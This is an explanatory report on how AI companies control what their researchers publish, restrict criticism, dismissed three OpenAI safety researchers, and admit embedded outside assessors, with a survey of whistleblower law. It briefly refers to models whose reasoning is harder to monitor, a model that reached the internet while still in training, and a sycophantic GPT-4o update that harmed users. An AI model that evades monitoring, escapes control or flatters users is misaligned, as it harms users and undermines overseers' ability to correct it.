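A short delay to file a patent or close a security hole does the public little harm. Protecting the company's reputation is a more troublesome reason to hold back a paper, because a result can be both embarrassing and true. A company's researchers might complete 20 studies comparing its models with a competitor's, ten of which favour the company. If reviewers cleared nine of those ten and only four of the others, 69 per cent of the 13 published papers would favour the company, compared with half of all the studies. The published papers would mislead the public as a group even if each one were accurate.

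### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

In 2020 Google began checking research more systematically for risks to its reputation. That December, Reuters, which had seen internal documents, reported that researchers now had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on "sensitive topics", including analysing faces, sorting people by race or political affiliation, and recommending content. This check was in addition to the usual one for trade secrets. Google explained internally that even projects that looked harmless increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal problems.

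Reuters also reported that a senior manager had told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a paper on recommendation systems. The draft had warned that such systems can spread disinformation and contribute to political polarisation. The published version said instead that they can promote accurate information and diversity of content. The change protected no trade secret, and it gave readers a different idea of the technology.

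The best-known dispute concerned *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper by the linguist Emily Bender, Google's ethical AI co-lead Timnit Gebru and others. The paper argued that very large language models, which Google was building, use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from training data too big to document, and produce fluent text that people mistake for a sign of understanding.

In November 2020 Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She asked who had objected and why, and said she would agree a date to leave if the company would not meet her conditions. On 2 December Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

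Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the authors had submitted the paper for review a day before their deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. He also said it ignored work showing that newer models were more efficient and that developers could reduce bias. Gebru's supporters at Google answered that reviewers often cleared papers within a day, and that they normally looked for confidential material and left it to the journal or conference to identify relevant research a paper had missed.

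Dean's point about the missing research was an ordinary scholarly criticism, and it may have been right. But conferences have their own reviewers to judge such things, and FAccT's reviewers accepted the paper. Google would have had a much better case if it had given the authors written criticisms and time to answer them. In February 2021 it also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, a co-author who had led the team with Gebru, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. It then promised to make its review procedures clearer.

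### Later disputes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune in August that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on the risks of very powerful AI. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what it considered fit to publish. OpenAI replied in general terms that it was proud of its safety record and thought rigorous debate was crucial.

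At Google DeepMind the main complaint was about competition. In April 2025 the Financial Times spoke to seven current and former research scientists and reported that the laboratory had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and that researchers had to persuade more people before they could publish. Some of the scientists said the laboratory had blocked a paper that made Google's Gemini model look worse than its rivals, and another that revealed weaknesses in ChatGPT. A person close to the company denied that it suppressed security findings and said it routinely published them after warning the developer affected. Google DeepMind said its changes preserved its teams' ability to publish.

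Companies have a commercial reason to embargo papers, since competitors can use what they publish. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. But a paper on making a model safer can also reveal how the developer trains it, so a rule meant to protect commercial secrets can delay the release of safety methods that other laboratories could use.

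A third dispute involved economists at OpenAI. Wired reported in December 2025 that at least two members of the company's economic research team had left, and that one of them, Tom Cunningham, had told colleagues the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal memo that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that it also had to build solutions because it was putting AI into the world as well as studying it. OpenAI said the team's work was rigorous and covered disruption as well as benefits.

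Kwon's argument is a reasonable case for doing more than publishing. But a government that has to prepare for job losses needs the estimate whether or not OpenAI has a remedy ready, so the argument is a poor reason to publish less.

Most of what the public knows about these reviews comes from people who left or who spoke anonymously, and they are more likely to describe the papers a company blocked than the many it approved. The companies also publish some very unflattering results. OpenAI, for example, disclosed how much control Astra has over its written notes. Outsiders can't tell how often companies refuse papers to protect their reputations without a list of the papers each company refused and the reasons.

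### The price of criticism

A confidentiality clause forbids staff to reveal company information, while a non-disparagement clause forbids them to criticise the company, even when they rely only on public facts. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to accept both.

In May of that year the news site Vox reported that people who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned, and that the agreement forbade them to mention that it existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, and Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that he gave up his equity so that he could criticise the company later. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Within days it dropped the terms and began to release former staff from them. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* quotes Sam Altman as saying that the company wanted employees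 to "raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so".

A threat like this can work even if the company never carries it out, because an engineer with most of her savings in OpenAI shares could not know whether she would be the first person it was used against. The old terms would have made it very expensive for David Robinson to attack the company's safety culture in The Atlantic, as he did in 2026.

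In July 2024 the Washington Post reported another complaint, which whistleblowers had made to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator. They said OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from going to regulators and made them give up any reward for doing so. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make disclosures the law allows.

### Letters from employees

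On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many dangers of AI break no law. They asked companies to make four promises:

- no agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no financial punishment for it;
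- an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent body;
- freedom for staff to criticise publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- no retaliation against people who reveal confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The last of these is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee decides when the other routes have failed. But the signatories said that people should use a trustworthy anonymous route, if the company had one, before going public. OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous hotline and a board committee on safety.

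Two years later, in July 2026, staff from several companies published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the American government to slow AI development. Far more people signed this letter. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that she and 1,385 others had signed. She guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of everyone working at the frontier laboratories.

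Signing became less risky once executives began to agree. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace, and Altman endorsed the idea. Employees were also posting blunt opinions under their own names. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI wrote on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so, according to an AFP report in The Standard. OpenAI dismissed him about three weeks later.

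### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with three people who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They were Korbak, Wang and Mikita Balesni. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the company had accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said that the misconduct went beyond that.

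All three worked on safety and alignment. Korbak and Balesni led an influential paper on whether people can monitor a model's chain of thought. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of the three had also helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

The company gave each of them a different explanation, by their own accounts:

- **Korbak** had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says the head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. He says nobody told him what he had said wrong or put anything in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job".
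- **Balesni** says he learned in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that OpenAI suspected him of leaking its intellectual property, which he denies. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that he was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable.
- **Wang** says OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, that she twice asked the IT team to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake she told the executive immediately.

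On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. It says that Balesni kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and had support from directors and executives. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also deny being the source of an article in The Information about new OpenAI designs whose reasoning is harder to monitor.

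The letter's recommendations do not include giving them their jobs back. It calls on OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside assessors in the company, to preserve people's ability to monitor frontier models, and to let its safety researchers talk openly with outside experts. It also asks for clear rules on how employees may work with them, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

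OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a note, which Financial Express prints. They agreed with the letter on monitoring and outside assessors, praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas, and denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They said their investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but would not say what it was, because the company generally keeps employment matters private.

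The letter already mentions the email that Wang opened, so OpenAI must mean something else, or a more serious version of the same event. The public does not know what information the company thinks anyone shared, who received it, which written rule they broke, or whether METR got anything it should not have had.

Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. The three had criticised it publicly for weeks without losing their jobs, and a company that wanted to silence them could expect dismissals to attract much more attention than their posts had. Mishandling confidential information is a normal reason for dismissal, and an employer that describes the offence publicly may reveal the secret or face a defamation claim.

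A company can tolerate researchers' public opinions without tolerating their close contact with people who can investigate it. All three accounts are specific, but OpenAI has answered them only with a general statement. Korbak thinks the real reason for his dismissal was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents, but he has published no proof. OpenAI could reduce the doubt without publishing secrets by letting an independent lawyer examine the evidence and state whether it supports each dismissal.

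An earlier case makes outsiders more suspicious. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said the supposed leak was a document of safety ideas that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, and that he had earlier annoyed managers by taking a security concern to the board. OpenAI said his concerns had not led to his departure.

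The dismissals could discourage other safety staff from sharing information with outside groups, even if OpenAI was right about all three. An employee who works with METR needs to know whether she may describe a fault in a monitor, show a transcript or mention an unreleased model. If Korbak, whose job was to talk to METR, could be dismissed for misjudging what to share, a cautious colleague will probably say as little as possible.

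### Outside assessors inside the laboratories

OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported independent tests of early, unreleased models since GPT-4. But these testers mostly sent questions to a model and saw little of the company. Even in the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research had only six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents whose judgement they considered worse than a person's.

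An embedded assessor instead works inside the company for weeks or months. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why. A laboratory cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. But it can show the material to outsiders with the right expertise and no financial stake, who then publish their conclusions.

In October Anthropic gave six METR employees what it calls employee-like access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to alignment colleagues. METR is so far the only assessor with this much access, and it can publish without Anthropic's permission. Assessors on a middle tier see less but can also publish without permission. Those on the lowest tier, such as the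 biosafety group SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with two of the four that OpenAI agreed in November.

| Assessor | What it may see | What it may publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Its conclusions, without prior approval. Anthropic may remove customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model design |
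| Apollo Research at OpenAI, for four months | Code, data, training records and models relevant to agreed questions, and employees whom OpenAI has authorised | Two reports. OpenAI may have confidential evidence removed |
| Transluce at OpenAI, for six weeks from early December | A handful of models with their full chains of thought, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety documents | Its report on released models only. OpenAI may request the removal of non-public information |

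Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to the "employee-like" access that Altman promised in September. Korbak called that promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back", in a post quoted in an NPR report carried by WNYC. Balesni says that in the week he left, assessors were still haggling with OpenAI over small improvements, and that nobody could explain to him why, given Altman's promise. OpenAI's head of frontier assurance, Lama Ahmad, replied to the critics that the company was opening some of its most sensitive tools and models.

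The restriction on Transluce is awkward because the model that reached the internet on 20 September was still in training, and Transluce could not tell the public what it learned about such a model unless OpenAI released it. But its complete report will go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, so directors will not have to depend on the chief executive for the results. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will publish a list of the access it requested but did not get.

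According to the terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, Apollo has to find the logs or ask the company to confirm it. If the company declines, Apollo may say so publicly. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but an engineer who expects OpenAI to trace such a remark back to her may not make it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential to the deal.

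Thezvi's more basic objection is that none of the four assessors at OpenAI has the job of checking whether the company follows its own safety rules. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI approves many of the people who will assess it and can set different terms for each group. Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published agreements support these points.

The public may learn little even when a company gives outside researchers wide access. METR saw internal data and interviewed staff for a study, published on 5 November, of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company removed most of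 the evidence METR had found most informative.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would also show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was warning about. The safety reason is serious, but it also suits the company's commercial interest, and readers who can't see the evidence can't tell how much each reason mattered.

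METR could at least disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

McCandlish says this study began before the embedded programme and was separate from it. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the study, but under the October terms it can remove only narrow categories. METR's first report under those terms will show whether readers get more of the evidence. A company could still use the exception for legally privileged material to keep an awkward study from METR's readers, by putting the study under a lawyer's direction.

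Anthropic compares its programme to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. The comparison overstates the programme's independence, since a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors.

### Whom the law protects

Private employers in California can generally dismiss employees without giving a reason, but not to punish them for certain disclosures. The table lists the main rules for AI staff and a proposed federal law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025.

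| Law | Who is protected | Which disclosures | To whom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 (California) | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
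| EU Whistleblower Directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Current and former staff, contractors, job applicants and others who learned of the breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act and of many other EU laws | The company or a public authority, and the public in limited cases |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, security lapses that could let someone steal the technology, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal agencies, Congress or people inside the company |

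SB 53 also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with senior officers and directors every quarter. In Europe, people can report directly to the EU's AI Office through an online tool. The EU whistleblower directive protects people who go to the press if the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. It is of limited use to a researcher employed in San Francisco because it works through the national laws of EU countries.

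The October dismissals show how narrow the protection under California's SB 53 is. Korbak, Wang and Balesni probably held jobs that the law covers, but it does not protect disclosures to METR, which is a private organisation. Korbak's warnings to his own managers give him a stronger claim. If he could show that they contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. But he would first have to persuade a court that he had reasonable cause to believe there was a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and a general worry that models are becoming harder to monitor might not be enough.

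SB 53 does not cover contractors, who do much of the red-teaming, or product engineers who discover a danger outside their responsibilities. Nor would it have protected a tester who wanted to warn regulators about the sycophantic GPT-4o update, because flattery that harms users one at a time does not meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but only if they reasonably believe that someone has broken a law. The federal bill would cover contractors and some dangers that are legal, but it too leaves out people who go to a newspaper or a non-profit.

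None of these laws gives a researcher the right to publish. If the woman who tested the reference assistant believes that it breaks discrimination law, she can tell a California regulator, and her employer cannot legally punish her for doing so. But if the company refuses to let her publish her paper, developers whose assistants have the same fault will have to discover it themselves.
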